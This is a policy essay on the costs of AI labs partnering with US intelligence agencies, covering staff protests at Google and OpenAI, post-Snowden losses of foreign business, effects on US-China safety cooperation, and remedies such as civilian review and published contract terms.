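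In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). By a later count, more than 6,400 had signed and at least 13 had resigned (Jerusalem Post, *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees*). On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let its Pentagon contract lapse the following March. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon kept the programme because Amazon and Microsoft took over the work (Nolan 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

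Google's staff had much less influence in 2026 than in 2018. The company had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and in spring 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 560 employees had asked the chief executive to refuse, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). The number later reached about 1,000, roughly 0.5 percent of nearly 200,000 employees. The 4,000 who signed in 2018 were nearly 5 percent of about 85,000.

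The smaller share does not prove that fewer people objected. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher says that many colleagues had never heard of the deal. A former employee who resigned over Maven says that Google has since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs have made people more cautious. Google could also point to competitors that had signed similar contracts.

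Even so, a lab can lose people who matter to its safety work over these disputes. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called it "shameful". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon agreement, citing surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation.

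The signatures and resignations are good evidence that association with these agencies can turn staff against their employer, but those staff were protesting against surveillance and weapons. There has been no comparable public protest against labs that take the FBI's or the NSA's advice on guarding model weights. If a lab takes that advice and also sells to the agencies, its staff may still not distinguish between the two.

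### Foreign customers and governments

The boldest predictions after the Snowden leaks were about foreign sales. ITIF (2013), a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion by 2016 if competitors took 10 to 20 percent of the foreign market from them. The estimate relied partly on a survey in which 10 percent of foreign respondents, only about 20 people, had cancelled a project with an American provider. Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* put the possible loss as high as $180 billion, but only if customers cared more about spying than about the benefits of the cloud. Fortune (2015) reported that ITIF by then thought the cost would "likely far exceed" $35 billion.

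Most customers seem to have cared more about the benefits of American cloud services than about surveillance. Amazon's cloud sales rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group. These figures don't prove that American companies lost nothing, since they might have grown faster without the disclosures. A better test came in 2016, when Microsoft began offering a German cloud in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data. The service cost more and had fewer features, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018.

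Governments were less forgiving. In December 2013 Brazil chose Sweden's Saab over Boeing for a $4.5 billion fighter jet order, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA had ruined Boeing's chances. The German government ended a contract with Verizon in 2014. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that thousands of companies used to move Europeans' data to the United States, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement, citing Section 702 and Executive Order 12333.

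Engineers resisted the agencies longest. In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, declared that mass monitoring is an attack and that the designers of its standards should make such monitoring harder. The NSA later asked the International Organization for Standardization to adopt Simon and Speck, two ciphers it had designed for small devices. Delegates from several countries, including the American allies Germany and Japan, objected, and some cited the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions in 2017. The organisation rejected the rest in 2018, although outside cryptographers had found no serious weakness in them. A sound NSA design for protecting model weights could meet the same resistance abroad.

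There is less evidence about AI companies. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data. But Europeans now have other reasons to avoid American suppliers, including the export controls that cut them off from Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. Past losses, especially of government business, are well documented, but nobody can say how much business an AI lab would lose through ties with the NSA.

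### Cooperation with China

China also bought less American technology after 2013. Cisco had 60 products on the central government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014, Reuters reported. Some of this was protectionism that Beijing would probably have pursued anyway, but its suspicion of American technology has lasted. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip it sold there, which Nvidia denied.

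A safety agreement between the United States and China would require each side to trust some of the other's tests. The NSA is unlikely to share its tests with a Chinese lab, and the lab would probably not run them on an unreleased model. Chinese researchers might also hesitate to tell an American colleague about a dangerous flaw if they thought the colleague reported to an intelligence agency.

A precedent from the 1990s is somewhat reassuring. Scientists from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked with their Russian counterparts to protect Russian plutonium and uranium from theft. Both groups had spent their careers building weapons to use against the other's country, and that expertise made the cooperation possible. Any serious agreement on AI would need the security services' consent anyway.

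This is the least certain of the harms. The argument for it rests on analogies, and the dispute over distillation would strain relations even if no lab worked with the NSA. The harm would be easier to avoid if some safety researchers stayed outside the partnership and kept their own contacts in China.

### The cost of refusing help

Supporters of the partnership reply that only a state can match another state's spies, and RAND's study of model weights partly supports them. A lab can end an unpopular agreement with the NSA but cannot undo the theft of its weights. A theft would damage public trust too. In AIPI's poll, 71 percent of respondents prioritized keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies over developers' freedom to innovate.

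Refusing help also does not keep the agencies away. The Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven, and Section 702 can compel unwilling companies to assist the NSA. A lab that turns down warnings about hackers could face the same surveillance demands and have worse security.

This is a good argument for accepting threat warnings and break-in tests. It is a much weaker argument for selling models for surveillance or letting an agency decide what a lab may publish, because neither protects the weights. It also applies less to advocacy groups, which would share the agencies' bad reputation but have no weights to protect.

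### Remedies

Some of the safeguards that critics wanted existed until June 2026. In a July 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), civil society groups asked the government to ban or heavily restrict uses of AI such as mass surveillance and predictive policing, and to collect only the data that each programme needed. President Biden's NSM-25 came with a framework that prohibited some uses and set minimum safeguards for others. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum without a similar framework.

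EPIC also criticises NSPM-11 for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when the law protects many non-citizens too. A memorandum cannot repeal those protections, but officials who use it to write contracts may check only for harm to citizens.

The most common proposal is to put a civilian body in front of the intelligence agencies, and the public seems to like it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, compared with 59 percent for government testing in AIPI's poll. The polls used different wording, so the real gap may be smaller. A civilian name is not enough by itself, since NIST put its own name on the NSA's flawed random-number generator. The civilian body also needs experts who can challenge the agency and permission to publish their disagreement.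 CAISI has too little of either, given its small budget and paused reports.

Publishing contract terms would help users and staff see what a lab has agreed to. OpenAI has released parts of its Pentagon contract. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called the March changes a step in the right direction, but told the San Antonio Observer that he needed to see the whole contract to judge it. The full text matters because the new terms, which use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", may not cover Americans' messages that an agency collects incidentally while watching foreigners.

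Labs would have to publish the terms of any partnership themselves, because the NSA can refuse to release them. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for records of the agency's dealings with Google after the Chinese break-in of 2010, the NSA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any, and a federal appeals court upheld that response in 2012. A lab could at least disclose which agencies it works with, what data they receive, who pays whom, and whether an agency may use what it learns against foreign networks, since this information would be of little use to spies.

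Congress and inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, can review secrets that a lab cannot publish, but they often cannot tell the public what they find. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew that the answer was wrong but could not say so, and the public learned the truth from Snowden three months later. Inspectors general also risk dismissal by the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, who had earlier held the same post at the NSA. Reviewers would be more useful to labs and their users if the law required them to publish an unclassified finding by a fixed date.

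Limiting help to defence would deal with the objection most directly. In December 2013 a panel that President Obama had appointed recommended making the NSA's defensive arm a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and eavesdropping staff in 2016. It set up a separate cybersecurity directorate in 2019, but its present director is replacing the directorates again. A lab therefore cannot choose to deal only with defenders. It can accept warnings and security reviews, decline to sell hacking tools, and write into its agreement that the agency may not use what it finds for attacks. Neither the lab nor outsiders could verify that the NSA kept such a promise, so the lab's safest course is to limit what the agency's staff can see and take away.
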